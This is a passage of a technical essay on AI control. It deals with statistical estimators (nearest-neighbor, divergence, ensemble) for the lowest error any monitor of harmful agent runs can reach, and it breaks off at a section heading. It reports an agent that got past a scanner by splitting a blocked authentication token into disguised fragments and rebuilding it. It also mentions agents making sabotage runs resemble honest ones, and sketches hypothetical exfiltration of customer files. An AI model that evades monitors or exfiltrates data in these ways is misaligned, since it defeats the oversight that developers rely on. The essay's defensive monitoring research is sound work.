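A monitor that must block an action before it executes can use evidence from earlier in the run but not from later steps. A monitor that judges whole runs gains most when the harm is spread over many steps. If each step of a sabotaged run shifts a normally distributed score by one standard deviation, the balanced floor is 31% for a single step but about 5% for 11 independent steps.

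The gain largely disappears when a harmful run contains a single harmful action. If that action could be anywhere in the run and the other actions are independent of it, the run's likelihood ratio is the average of the actions' ratios, not their product. One action with a ratio of 1,000 among 199 with a ratio of 1 gives the run a ratio of only about 6. Harm is about 200 times as common per run as per action, so the odds of harm are roughly 1 to 10 for both the run and the action.

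However, actions in the same run are rarely independent, and looking at them together can reveal more than looking at each one alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that a scanner blocked from using an authentication token. The agent split the token into two disguised fragments and rebuilt it at runtime. OpenAI uses the case to show that a sequence can be unacceptable even when every step looks acceptable, and it now monitors whole trajectories.

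Pooling data over an agent's history tests whether that agent tends to cause harm. This resembles the case of the social media account if the tendency persists from run to run. A conclusion about the agent may come too late to stop the first harmful runs, and it does not identify which runs were harmful.

Dependence between runs can also weaken the gain. An honest agent with an unusual but legitimate workflow will look suspicious in every run, so the tenth run adds little to the first nine. If the mean scores of the two classes differ by one standard deviation on each run, and the scores of any two runs have a correlation of 0.3 within each class, the balanced floor stays at or above 18% however many runs the monitor reads. With independent runs, it would approach zero. Chakraborty and colleagues likewise find that more samples are needed when dependent groups are larger or the dependence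 is stronger.

### The quantity to estimate

When a deployed monitor's alarms go to people, the most useful floor is the lowest miss rate at a false positive rate those people can handle. Both rates should be measured per action, per run or per agent, depending on which the monitor acts on. When alarms trigger an automatic response, the cost-weighted floor may be better, if the developer can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

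Most published estimators target either the plain floor at the natural base rate or the balanced floor. A balanced floor of 5% means that any monitor's miss rate and false positive rate add up to at least 10%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, every monitor misses at least 9.9% of harmful actions. In the bell-curve case the true minimum is 42%, so a developer who relied on the 9.9% figure would keep trying to improve a monitor that was already the best possible.

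Balanced error can also make a monitor look better than it is at low false positive rates. Suppose another monitor for the same actions gives only yes-or-no verdicts and makes the same decisions as the balanced rule. Its balanced error equals the floor, so it has no excess error by that measure. But to lower its false positive rate to 0.1%, the developer would have to keep a random 2% of its alarms and discard the rest, and the monitor would then miss 98% of harmful actions. A monitor that ranked its alarms by likelihood ratio could catch more than half of them at the same false positive rate.

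## What do nearest-neighbor estimates show?

Nearest-neighbor estimators rely on similar transcripts being about equally likely to be harmful. If nearly identical runs often have different labels, the transcripts probably leave the label uncertain, and the rate of disagreement indicates how high the floor is. The method estimates the plain floor, or the balanced floor if half the runs are harmful.

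### From neighbor error to the floor

The one-nearest-neighbor rule classifies a new run by finding the most similar run in a labeled collection and copying its label. Two runs might count as similar if few edits turn the text of one into the text of the other, but more often similarity means a short distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts.

Suppose the new run has the view x and its nearest neighbor has the view x′. The rule is wrong when their labels differ. If the two labels are independent given the views, the probability of this is:

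η(x)(1 − η(x′)) + (1 − η(x))η(x′)

As the collection grows, the neighbor gets closer to x, and η(x′) approaches η(x). Each term then approaches η(x)(1 − η(x)), so the rule's average error approaches:

R_NN = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))]

Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, used this limit to bound the floor, R*, from both sides:

R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The left side holds because no rule can have an error rate below the floor. For the right side, let r be the smaller of η and 1 − η, which is the best rule's chance of error at a given view. The neighbor rule's chance of error there is 2r − 2r². The average of r is R*, and the average of r² is at least R*², so the average of 2r − 2r² is at most 2R* − 2R*².

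Solving the right side for R* gives a lower bound on the floor:

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)) / 2

If R_NN is 18%, the square root is 0.8, and the floor is between 10% and 18%. Cover and Hart's bounds are the tightest possible. The floor is 10% if the best decision has a 10% chance of being wrong on each run. It is 18% if 36% of runs have even odds of being harmful and the transcripts show for certain whether each of the others is harmful.

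A monitor's error rate can narrow the range. If a monitor is wrong on 12% of these runs, the floor is between 10% and 12%, so a better monitor could reduce the error by at most 2 percentage points.

For the hypothetical company's 1,000 transcripts, R_NN is 15.5%, which puts the floor between 8.5% and 15.5% (the true value is 10.5%). The company's monitor has a 22.5% error rate, so at least 7 points of that are excess error.

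These conclusions depend on the neighbor rule's error with unlimited data. As *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2014) explains, Cover and Hart assumed that at every possible view, either η is continuous or that exact view has a positive probability of recurring. Later proofs removed this condition for inputs that are lists of numbers. But a developer cannot determine how close the error is to its limit after a few thousand runs from a proof that it eventually converges.

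### More neighbors and larger samples

The estimate can also use a majority vote among the k nearest runs. As k grows, the vote shows more reliably whether η is above one half, so the limit of the error approaches the floor. With two classes and at least three neighbors, the limit is at most (1 + 1/√k) times the floor, so dividing the limit by this factor gives a lower bound on the floor.

Using a few extra neighbors can make the lower bound worse. If the best decision has a 10% chance of being wrong on every run, the three-neighbor rule has a limiting error of 12.2%. That is a much better upper bound than the 18% from a single neighbor, but dividing it by 1.58 gives a lower bound of only 7.8%, compared with 10% from a single neighbor. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) also found that the lower bound became less informative on real data as the number of neighbors rose from 1 to 9 (*Evaluating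 Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee*).

Another approach takes the share of harmful runs among the k neighbors as an estimate of η and puts it into the formula for the floor. With few neighbors, the result tends to be too low. If η is 0.5 and k is 3, the estimated chance of error averages 25% instead of 50%, because three labels are often more one-sided than the true odds.

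Using many neighbors solves these problems only if they are all close to the new run, which requires more data. Snapp and Xu, in *Estimating the Bayes Risk from Sample Data*, tried to avoid this requirement by extrapolating. They measured the neighbor rule's error at several sample sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and used the value the curve approaches as their estimate of the error with unlimited data.

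A test of the method used two classes with overlapping bell curves, where the floor is 15.9%, and samples of 10 to 3,000 examples. With one neighbor, the estimated range for the floor was 11.5% to 22.9%. With 63 neighbors and a sharper version of the k-neighbor bound, the range was 15.3% to 16.1%. Results were almost the same when each example had five numbers instead of one.

Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh showed in *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier* that, for smooth distributions, the gap between the one-neighbor error and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(2/d), where M is the number of labeled examples and d is the number of values in each. Halving the gap takes about 6 times as much data when d is 5, but about 10¹⁵ times as much when d is 100, and a typical text embedding has hundreds of values. The gap would shrink faster if transcripts vary in far fewer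 independent ways than their embeddings have values. They may, but a developer would need evidence of this.

The extrapolation also depends on what Snapp and Xu call "rather strong smoothness assumptions", which require the probability of each class to change gradually as the input changes. This is doubtful for agents, because a single command can turn an honest run into a harmful one.

### What goes wrong with agent transcripts

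With limited data, a run's nearest neighbor may differ greatly from it, and the neighbor rule then makes errors that are not caused by missing evidence. Suppose the transcripts always reveal whether a run is harmful, so the floor is zero. If the labeled runs are so sparse that 20% of runs have a nearest neighbor with the opposite label, the formula gives an incorrect lower bound of 11.3%. A monitor with a 12% error rate would then seem close to the best possible, although a better one could avoid all of its errors.

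Limited data usually raises the neighbor error in this way, but can lower it when harm is rare. Suppose 40% of the runs of an unusual type are harmful, while all ordinary runs are harmless. In a small collection, an unusual run's nearest neighbor will probably be an ordinary run, so the rule labels the unusual run harmless and is wrong 40% of the time. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbor would be another unusual run, and the rule would be wrong 48% of the time.

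Embeddings cause a separate problem because processing the transcript can raise the floor but never lower it. When the hypothetical company logged the destination of each push, the floor fell from 10.5% to 4.5%. If an embedding of the transcript and log lost the destination, the neighbor method would produce a lower bound of 8.5%, even with unlimited data. That bound is correct for classifiers that are given only the embedding, but a monitor that has the log can do much better.

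The upper bound avoids this weakness because embedding a transcript and copying its nearest neighbor's label is itself a way of classifying the full text. But only the lower bound can show that a monitor has little room to improve.

Rimanic and colleagues analyze the safety of embeddings (how little they raise the floor) and their smoothness (how easily a classifier can recover the original η from them). Their bound on how far the k-neighbor error exceeds the text's floor has three terms. The first shrinks as k grows, and the second shrinks as the number of labeled examples grows relative to k. The third depends on how badly a smooth function of the embedding approximates η, and it stays the same regardless of how much data the developer collects. The bound's constants are unspecified, so a developer cannot subtract these terms from a measured error to obtain the floor.

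Runs of the same task are not independent samples, and this can bias the estimate in either direction. If all runs of each task have the same label, a run's nearest neighbor will usually be another run of that task, and the rule will predict the right label just by matching runs from the same task. Its error may then be too low to serve as an upper bound on the irreducible error for new tasks. The developer can exclude neighbors from the same task, but the remaining neighbors will be less similar, which usually makes the error too high.

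The opposite bias can be extreme. Suppose a test set contains two long transcripts for each of 1,000 tasks, and the two differ in a single command. The harmful run uploads a customer file to an outside server, while the honest run saves it locally. Transcripts of different tasks have little in common, so each run's nearest neighbor is the other run of the same task, which has the opposite label.

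The nearest-neighbor rule is wrong on every run, and with an error of 100%, the inverted formula is undefined because it requires the square root of −1. But the irreducible error is zero, because a monitor that reads the command is always right.

A developer would notice an error of 100%, since the limit can never exceed 50%, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If only 30% of runs had such twins and all other runs had neighbors with the same label, the nearest-neighbor error would be 30%. The formula would then give a plausible lower bound of 18%, although the floor would still be zero.

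Collecting more runs of each task might not improve the estimate until the collection was very large. If the new runs also differed in wording and in the order of their steps, one command would add little to the distance between them. The nearest neighbor would then predict a run's label little better than chance, and the estimated floor would be close to 50%. The error would approach zero only once the collection was so dense that the nearest neighbor almost always contained the same kind of command. This is consistent with Cover and Hart's theorem, which applies to unlimited data.

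### Trying many embeddings

*Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) describes Snoopy, a program that reduces the dependence on any one embedding. A developer gives it a labeled dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy computes the one-neighbor error under each of many embeddings, converts each error into a lower bound with Cover and Hart's formula, and takes the smallest result as its estimate of the irreducible error. If the estimate is low enough to allow the target accuracy, Snoopy reports that the target is realistic.

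For each embedding, the estimate breaks down as follows:

estimate = floor + embedding loss + finite-sample gap − slack

The embedding loss is how much the embedding raises the irreducible error. The finite-sample gap is the difference between the estimate and the value it would reach with unlimited data. The slack is the difference between that value and the irreducible error given the embedding. It exists because Cover and Hart's lower bound is not always exact.

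If the loss and the gap add up to at least the slack for every embedding, none of the estimates is below the true floor, so the smallest estimate is the most accurate. Renggli and colleagues argue that this condition held in their experiments at reasonable levels of label noise, but they point out that one cannot determine any of the three quantities in practice.

Even when the condition holds, the result is only guaranteed to be at or above the floor. This suits Snoopy's purpose, because it prevents the program from approving a target that no model can reach. But a developer who wants to show that a monitor cannot improve needs a lower bound on the floor.

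Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on three image datasets and three text datasets, with more than 15 embeddings for each kind of data. They replaced some labels at random, which raises the error floor by an amount that can be calculated from the original floor. They also tested it on images with real labeling errors. Snoopy's estimates were mostly at least as good as those from trained models, and Snoopy was usually much faster.

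The gap between the estimate and the best known error depended heavily on the embedding. On IMDB, a set of movie reviews, the gap was twice as large with the text embedding USE-Large as with XLNet. On SST2, another text dataset, it was 1.5 times as large with XLNet as with USE-Large. Snoopy takes the minimum estimate across embeddings because no single embedding was best for both datasets.

On IMDB, however, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings had a lower error than Snoopy's estimate of the floor. Unless sampling error explains the difference, the estimate was too high even after taking the minimum. A developer who relied on a similarly high estimate for agent transcripts might stop improving a monitor that a simple classifier could beat.

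Snoopy also estimates how many more examples a developer would need to reach a target error, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the error and the sample size. The fitted error approaches zero as the sample grows, even if the irreducible error is higher, so Renggli and colleagues recommend this method only for small increases in sample size. In one test on images with random label errors, the method estimated that reaching a target equal to the noise level would require more than 16 million examples, which they consider untrustworthy.

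Taking the minimum helps only when at least one embedding keeps an important detail that others lose. It cannot make dependent runs independent. In the twins example, any embedding that mainly reflects a transcript's overall content would place the two transcripts next to each other. An embedding that recorded only the type of command would reduce the estimate to zero, but a developer who knew to build it would already know how to build the better monitor.

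If the test set is small, adding embeddings can also make the final estimate too low, because the smallest of many noisy estimates may be low by chance. Renggli and colleagues leave open how to make an estimator handle adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a classifier. This matters for monitoring because an agent might deliberately make its harmful runs resemble honest ones.

### Bounds that hold for every classifier

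In *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026) derive a bound that does not require unlimited data or independent samples. They choose a distance measure and a threshold. For each of many inputs, they collect the labels of all examples within the threshold and attach them to that input, as if it had occurred many times with different outcomes. This produces a constructed dataset.

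The central quantity, K, measures how often two labels attached to the same input disagree. By the theorem, every classifier has an error rate of at least K/2 on the constructed dataset. If all the inputs are distinct, the best classifier's error rate is also at most K. For example, if an input has eight harmless labels and two harmful ones, 16 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so K is 35.6% and the lowest possible error is between 17.8% and 35.6%. The exact value is 20%, because the best classifier predicts "harmless" and gets two of the ten labels wrong.

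Any classifier has to give the same answer every time it sees the same input, so whenever two of the input's labels differ, it gets at least one wrong. Counting these unavoidable errors over all pairs gives the lower bound of K/2.

The bound holds only on the constructed dataset. If the threshold is wide enough to include each run's twin but no other runs, every transcript in that dataset has one harmful label and one harmless label. K is then 100%, and every classifier is wrong at least half the time. With a slightly narrower threshold, each transcript keeps only its own label, and the bound falls to zero. The original transcripts are the same in both cases, and the monitor that reads the command always classifies them correctly.

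Gottschling and colleagues emphasize that their bounds depend on the chosen distance and threshold. They also give a limit on how much a classifier's error can differ between the constructed and original datasets, but this limit is useful only for classifiers whose output changes slowly as the input changes. A monitor whose output changes because of one command does not meet that condition.

Gottschling and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, show how large the difference can be. No classifier can be more than 91.88% accurate on their constructed test set, but the best published model that Renggli and colleagues list is 99.37% accurate on the original photographs. Another network, which Gottschling and colleagues tested on both sets, was 91.19% accurate on the original photographs and 79.30% accurate on the constructed set. They call such comparisons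 descriptive and do not present 91.88% as a limit for the original data.

They also consider an ideal case in which one can draw at least two independent labels for exactly the same input. The average disagreement between these labels then converges to E[2η(1 − η)], which is also the limit of the neighbor error. By their inequality, about 4,600 randomly chosen inputs with two labels each are enough to estimate this limit to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, however long or complicated the inputs are. They warn that this guarantee does not cover labels borrowed from similar inputs. If every agent transcript in a collection is unique and has only one label, borrowed labels are the only ones available for comparison.

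## What do divergence bounds show?

A divergence estimate measures how much harmful runs differ from harmless ones as a whole, and this difference can be converted into bounds on the irreducible error. The tightest of the standard divergence bounds depends on the same quantity as the nearest-neighbor error, which comes from checking the labels of neighboring runs. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than a developer might assume, because the methods look unrelated.

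### The floor as a divergence

An f-divergence is the average, over harmless runs, of some function φ of the likelihood ratio Λ:

divergence = E[φ(Λ(X)) | harmless]

The function must be convex, meaning its graph never curves downward. It must also be zero at 1, so that the divergence is zero when the two classes look exactly alike.

Suppose a command appears in 80% of harmful runs and 20% of harmless ones, and the monitor sees nothing else. The ratio of the harmful-run probability to the harmless-run probability is 4 when the command is present and 0.25 when it is absent. With φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, the average over harmless runs is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.6, which is the total variation. With φ(t) = (t − 1)², the average is 2.25, which is the chi-squared divergence.

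The floor can take this form at any base rate π. At each view, the best rule's error is the smaller of π × P(x | harmful) and (1 − π) × P(x | harmless). Dividing by P(x | harmless) and averaging over harmless runs gives:

floor = E[min(πΛ(X), 1 − π) | harmless]

A monitor that ignores the transcript can achieve an error of min(π, 1 − π). The most that using the transcript can reduce this error is an f-divergence with φ(t) = min(π, 1 − π) − min(πt, 1 − π). The graph of φ has a kink where the odds of harm are even.

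*Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues, 2018) explains that this kink makes the floor hard to estimate, so researchers bound it with smoother functions. Suppose a run has η = 0.5, but a developer's estimate of η is 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The estimated chance of error is then always 0.4, which is 0.1 too low. For the smooth function 2η(1 − η), the estimate is always 0.48, which is only 0.02 too low. If the noise halves, these gaps shrink to 0.05 and 0.005.

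### Three pairs of bounds

The Bhattacharyya bounds use the average BC = E[2√(η(1 − η))]:

½ − ½√(1 − BC²) ≤ floor ≤ ½BC

Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, derived a tighter pair from the Henze–Penrose divergence. Write P(x) for the share of all runs with view x, and let D be the sum over all views of:

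[π × P(x | harmful) − (1 − π) × P(x | harmless)]² / P(x)

The bounds are:

½ − ½√D ≤ floor ≤ ½ − ½D

D equals the Henze–Penrose divergence when the classes are equally common. Otherwise, the divergence is D rescaled so that it is zero when the classes look alike.

Fano's inequality reaches the floor through mutual information, the number of bits that the view supplies about the label. Let h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty about an event of probability p. Before reading the transcript, a monitor has h(π) bits of uncertainty about the label. Subtracting the mutual information leaves H bits. With two classes, Fano's inequality is:

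h(floor) ≥ H

To see why, note that once the best monitor has given its verdict, learning whether it was wrong would reveal the label. The uncertainty about whether it was wrong is at most h(floor) bits. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero, 2018) expresses an upper bound, floor ≤ ½H, in terms of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. That divergence equals the mutual information when the classes are weighted by their shares.

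For the hypothetical company's 1,000 transcripts, the label has 0.86 bits of uncertainty and the transcript supplies 0.50 of them, so H is 0.36. The three methods give these bounds on the true floor of 10.5%:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya | 5.6% | 23.1% |
| Mutual information | 6.9% | 18.1% |
| Henze–Penrose | 8.5% | 15.5% |

The Henze–Penrose upper bound is never higher than the mutual-information bound, which is never higher than the Bhattacharyya bound, because their contributions follow this order at every view. For example, if the best decision at a view has a 10% chance of being wrong, the view contributes 18% to the Henze–Penrose bound, 23% to the mutual-information bound and 30% to the Bhattacharyya bound. The three contributions are equal only when the chance of error is zero or one half.

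The Henze–Penrose lower bound is also always at least as high as the other two lower bounds. Berisha and colleagues proved this for the Bhattacharyya bound when the two classes are equally common. Jensen's inequality extends the result to both bounds at any base rate, because h(η) and 2√(η(1 − η)) are both concave functions of 4η(1 − η). Tighter bounds exist, but Berisha and colleagues note that estimating them requires at least partial knowledge of the two distributions.

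### Counting edges in a tree

The Henze–Penrose bounds have a further advantage: a developer can estimate D without first estimating how common each view is. The method pools the harmful and harmless runs and computes the distance between every pair, usually from embeddings. It then builds the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the runs. A tree on N runs has N − 1 links, or edges. If C of them join a harmful run to a harmless one, the estimate is:

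D ≈ 1 − 2C/N

Suppose the tree for 500 harmful and 500 harmless runs has 180 cross edges. Then D is 1 − 360/1,000 = 0.64. The lower bound on the error is ½ − ½√0.64 = 10%, and the upper bound is ½ − ½(0.64) = 18%. If the labels were unrelated to the transcripts, about 500 edges would cross, making D zero and the lower bound 50%. Only one edge would cross if the classes formed two distant clusters.

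Berisha and colleagues tested the method on bell-shaped distributions with eight values per example. In one case the floor was 10%, and the tree estimate of the upper bound averaged 16.5% with 1,000 samples. The Bhattacharyya upper bound was looser, at 22%, even though they computed it from the true distributions. With unlimited data, the tree estimate would be 14.6%, so the limited sample raised it by about two percentage points.

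In the other case, the estimated upper bound averaged 1.94%, close to the floor of 1.90%. Estimation error probably explains some of that closeness, because the bound equals the floor only when every uncertain case has exactly even odds, and overlapping bell curves also produce many cases with odds such as three to one.

Developers sometimes report the midpoint of the two bounds as a single estimate, but the midpoint can be too high when harmful runs are less common than safe ones. If 15% of runs are harmful and the classes look identical, the best rule is to allow everything, so the floor is 15%. The bounds are 15% and 25.5%, which puts their midpoint at 20.3%, well above the floor. *Fast Meta-Learning for Adaptive Hierarchical Classifier Design* (van den Burg and Hero, 2017) corrects this by capping the number of cross edges so that the midpoint never exceeds the rarer class's share. It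 also reduces random variation by averaging the counts from several trees, typically three, that have no edges in common.

### The same quantity as the nearest-neighbor error

The formula for D simplifies when we write it in terms of η. Among all runs, harmful ones with view x have a share of η(x)P(x), and harmless ones have a share of (1 − η(x))P(x). The difference is (2η(x) − 1)P(x). Squaring it and dividing by P(x) gives (2η(x) − 1)²P(x), and adding up over all views gives:

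D = E[(2η(X) − 1)²]

Because (2η − 1)² = 1 − 4η(1 − η), the upper bound becomes:

½ − ½D = E[2η(X)(1 − η(X))] = R_NN

This is R_NN, the limiting error of the one-nearest-neighbor rule. Replacing D with 1 − 2R_NN in the lower bound gives Cover and Hart's lower bound, ½ − ½√(1 − 2R_NN). With the same view and unlimited data, the two methods must therefore give the same range, whether or not a monitor's error is near the floor.

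The equality comes from the structure of the tree. In a very large sample, two runs joined by an edge have almost the same view, so their labels differ with probability 2η(1 − η). Each run has about two edges on average, whether its neighborhood is crowded or sparse, so no type of run gets extra weight. Renggli and colleagues observe that the nearest-neighbor method also counts links between opposite classes, but on a graph that joins each run only to its nearest neighbor.

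The two graphs overlap heavily even in small samples. If no two distances are equal, the shortest tree always includes the link from each run to its nearest neighbor. Each link can join at most two runs to their nearest neighbors, so at least half of the tree's edges are nearest-neighbor links. The two estimates therefore rely on much of the same evidence, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

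Divergence bounds can also fail where nearest-neighbor estimates do. For the 1,000 pairs of transcripts that differ in one command and have opposite labels, the tree has 1,999 edges, and all 1,000 edges within pairs connect opposite labels. If half of the other 999 do too, D comes out at about −0.5, although it cannot be negative. The true error floor for these transcripts is zero, but their nearest-neighbor error was 100%, which is also impossible as a value for the floor.

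### What high dimension does to the estimates

Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues derived a limit on the tree estimate's systematic error. If each run has d values and s measures how smooth the two distributions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, the error shrinks at least as fast as:

N^(−s²/(d(s + 1)))

For the smoothest distributions covered, the guaranteed error shrinks as N^(−1/(2d)). Halving it takes 16 times as much data when d is 2, about 65,000 times as much when d is 8, and about 10⁶⁰ times as much when d is 100. In simulations by Berisha and colleagues with d equal to 2, 4 and 8, the actual error fell faster than this. But they point out that for any fixed estimator, the error shrinks arbitrarily slowly on some distributions.

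The guarantee also requires that all values lie in a bounded range and that the frequency of each class changes gradually relative to its own size. Taken literally, the second condition rules out any region where one class never occurs. An agent's transcripts may violate this condition, for example if a command occurs only in sabotage.

Random variation is less of a problem because the variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N in any dimension, although the constant depends on d. A developer with many runs could get nearly the same estimate from every sample and still be far from the true value because of systematic error. Weighted ensembles of estimators can cancel part of that error, but they also need smoothness.

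*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) measured the errors on simulated data with known floors from 1% to 49%, using about 2,500 simulations for each setting. In one setting, the two classes formed interleaved clusters, with 20 values per example and 1,000 examples per class. The middle 95% of the tree's lower-bound estimates ranged from 4.2 percentage points below the true floor to 6.7 points above it. For the upper-bound estimates, the range was 1.9 to 17.9 points above the floor.

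An error of 6.7 points would turn a floor of 5% into a "lower bound" of 11.7%. Wheat and colleagues found that the bias changed with the true floor, the number of values, the sample size and the shape of the classes, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Nearest-neighbor estimates were more accurate overall, but they also became less accurate as the number of values grew.

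Results on real text are no better. Renggli and colleagues scored estimators on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is the score of random guessing. Even with the most favorable embedding, the tree's upper bound scored 0.51 on the IMDB movie reviews and 0.73 on SST2, mostly because the bound was too high.

High dimension can also hide a difference completely. Suppose harmless and harmful runs have the same center, but harmful runs vary twice as much in each of hundreds of independent values because sabotage takes many forms. If a typical harmless run lies 1 unit from the center, two harmless runs are about 1.4 units apart, a harmless and a harmful run are about 2.2 apart, and two harmful runs are about 2.8 apart. With 500 runs in each class, the shortest tree first joins the harmless runs with 499 edges. It then attaches each harmful run to a harmless one, which is closer than any other harmful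 run.

This produces 500 cross edges, the same number that random labels would produce, so the estimated floor is 50%. But a monitor that measured each run's distance from the center would make almost no errors. The nearest-neighbor rule also has an error of 50%, because it labels every run harmless.

*Cursive*, a 2026 paper on statistical tests of this kind, explains that links within the compact class become more common while links within the spread-out class become rarer, and these changes can cancel, leaving the number of cross edges almost unchanged. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) reports that, in simulations by Chen and Friedman, the cross-edge test had little or no power to detect differences in spread unless the sample was "astronomical". Chen and Friedman instead count the links within each class separately, which can reveal that the classes differ but does not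 give a new estimate of the floor.

*A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) estimates the same divergence by dividing the runs into pairs with the smallest total distance and counting the mixed pairs. In the example, one harmless pair and one harmful pair have a total distance of 4.2 units, compared with about 4.5 for two mixed pairs, so the method pairs runs with the same label and correctly finds a floor near zero. On the twin transcripts, however, it would pair every run with its opposite-labeled twin. When such methods disagree, a developer can suspect that the sample is too small, but agreement between them proves little.

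### Training a network to estimate the divergence

A neural network can learn which features of a transcript matter, instead of relying on a fixed distance. In the example of the scattered sabotage, it could learn to measure the distance from the center. Code harmful runs as s = 1 and harmless ones as s = −1, and train a network g to predict s with the smallest possible squared error. The ideal prediction is 2η − 1, whose average squared error is 1 − D. No network can do better, so:

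1 − E[(s − g(X))²] ≤ D

The left side is the network's estimate of the divergence. If the developer computes it on runs the network did not train on, it can only be too low, apart from sampling error. On its training runs, a network that had memorized every label would give a D of 1 and a floor of zero. Other f-divergences have similar formulas, in which training raises an estimate that cannot exceed the true divergence.

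Underestimating D makes both bounds on the floor too high. Suppose the true D is 0.64, which puts the floor between 10% and 18%, but the network's estimate is only 0.36. The formulas then give a range of 20% to 32%. The upper bound still holds, but the lower bound is wrong because the floor is at most 18%.

Fano's inequality has the same weakness when a developer estimates H from a trained monitor's cross-entropy loss, the average penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Measured in bits, that loss is at least H, so it can overestimate H. If the hypothetical company's monitor had a loss of 0.6 bits, Fano's formula would give a lower bound of 14.6%, above the true floor of 10.5%.

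Good convergence rates do not remove this problem. Yasaei Sekeh, Oselio and Hero cite a method by Nguyen and colleagues that fits the likelihood ratio directly. The method's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but only when the distributions are smooth enough. A developer would also need to know that the chosen network could represent the ratio well and that training had found a good fit.

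Another way to avoid the difficulty of high dimension is to reduce each transcript to a single number. *Approximating $f$-Divergences with Rank Statistics* (2026) estimates divergence by comparing the ranks of such numbers. At a fixed level of detail, with N examples in each class, its expected estimation error is at most proportional to 1/√N. A monitor's suspicion score is such a number, so a developer could estimate the divergence between the scores of harmful and harmless transcripts quite accurately. But that divergence can't exceed the divergence between the transcripts themselves, so this estimate also gives only an upper bound on the floor.

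A lower bound on the irreducible error requires an upper bound on the divergence, which means ruling out differences that the network has not found. An estimate that stops rising with further training does not rule them out, just as a plateau in a monitor's performance does not establish the irreducible error.

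## What do ensembles and repeated labels show?

Two unrelated ways to estimate the irreducible error are both called "ensemble" methods. One combines several estimates from the same transcripts so that their biases cancel. The other compares a single monitor with a group of monitors and infers the irreducible error from how much the group improves on its members. Repeated labels, such as several raters' votes on each transcript, allow a third method that requires neither distances between transcripts nor a trained monitor.

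### Averaging over neighborhood sizes

*Learning to Benchmark* (Noshad, Xu and Hero, 2019) estimates the floor directly instead of bounding it, even though the floor's formula has a kink. For each run, the method counts the harmful and harmless runs whose embeddings lie within a distance ε. The ratio of the two counts, adjusted for the size of each class, estimates the likelihood ratio Λ at that run. The method then puts these ratios into the formula for the floor.

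A large ball includes runs that differ from the one at its center, and this biases the ratio. If the distributions are smooth enough, the bias is a sum of terms proportional to ε, ε², ε³ and so on, where ε is the ball's radius. The developer can cancel these terms without knowing their sizes by combining estimates from different radii, because it knows how each term changes with ε. Suppose the true ratio is 4, a ball of radius 1 gives 3 and a ball of radius 2 gives 2. Giving the first estimate a weight of 2 and the second −1 recovers the true value, since 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

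With d values per run, the method needs more than d radii. If their relative sizes are ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, the weights must satisfy:

Σ wₗ = 1, and Σ wₗ ξₗⁱ = 0 for every i from 1 to d

The method picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, because large weights amplify noise. Earlier ensembles, such as the one by Moon and colleagues, averaged whole divergence estimates and relied on a function without a kink. Noshad and colleagues average the likelihood ratios before applying the kinked function.

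They prove that the mean squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N in any dimension. With a single radius, the best rate they prove is N^(−2/(d + 1)), so halving the mean squared error could take about 10¹⁵ times as much data when d is 100.

The faster rate depends on strong assumptions. The densities of the two classes must be differentiable at least d times, which means hundreds of times for a typical text embedding. Each density must also stay between two positive constants everywhere. Every possible view then occurs in both classes, so the method assumes that the floor is above zero.

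The rate also doesn't show how little the balls shrink as data is added. Halving every radius takes 2^(2d) times as much data, or about 10⁶⁰ times as much when d is 100, so in practice the cancellation has to work for large balls.

The weights also cause problems. With 10 values per run and 11 evenly spaced radii, the conditions force some weights to be as large as 462. Noshad and colleagues instead space the radii according to the roots of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard tool for approximating functions. This lowers the largest weight to about 1.3, but that weight belongs to the smallest ball, whose radius is about 1/200 of the largest ball's. In a sample of ordinary size, that ball would usually contain only the run at its center.

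Even so, the method did well in simulations with up to 100 values per example. For two bell-shaped classes with 10 values per example, the estimate approached the true irreducible error, while the Henze–Penrose bounds remained far from it. With 1,600 examples, Chebyshev spacing reduced the mean squared error relative to even spacing by 10% with 4 values per example and by 92% with 100.

On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the method estimated a floor of 0.14%. The best neural network that Noshad and colleagues list had an error of 0.21%. Nobody knows the true floor for MNIST, so this comparison could have shown that the estimate was too high, but not that it was too low.

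Agent transcripts can break the method because the weights add up to 1, so averaging does not remove an error that all the balls share. For example, the transcripts in each of the 1,000 pairs differ in a single command and have opposite labels. If every ball around a transcript contains the other member of its pair but no other transcript, every estimate of Λ is 1, and so is the weighted average. The method then reports an irreducible error of 50% when the true value is zero.

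### Comparing one monitor with several

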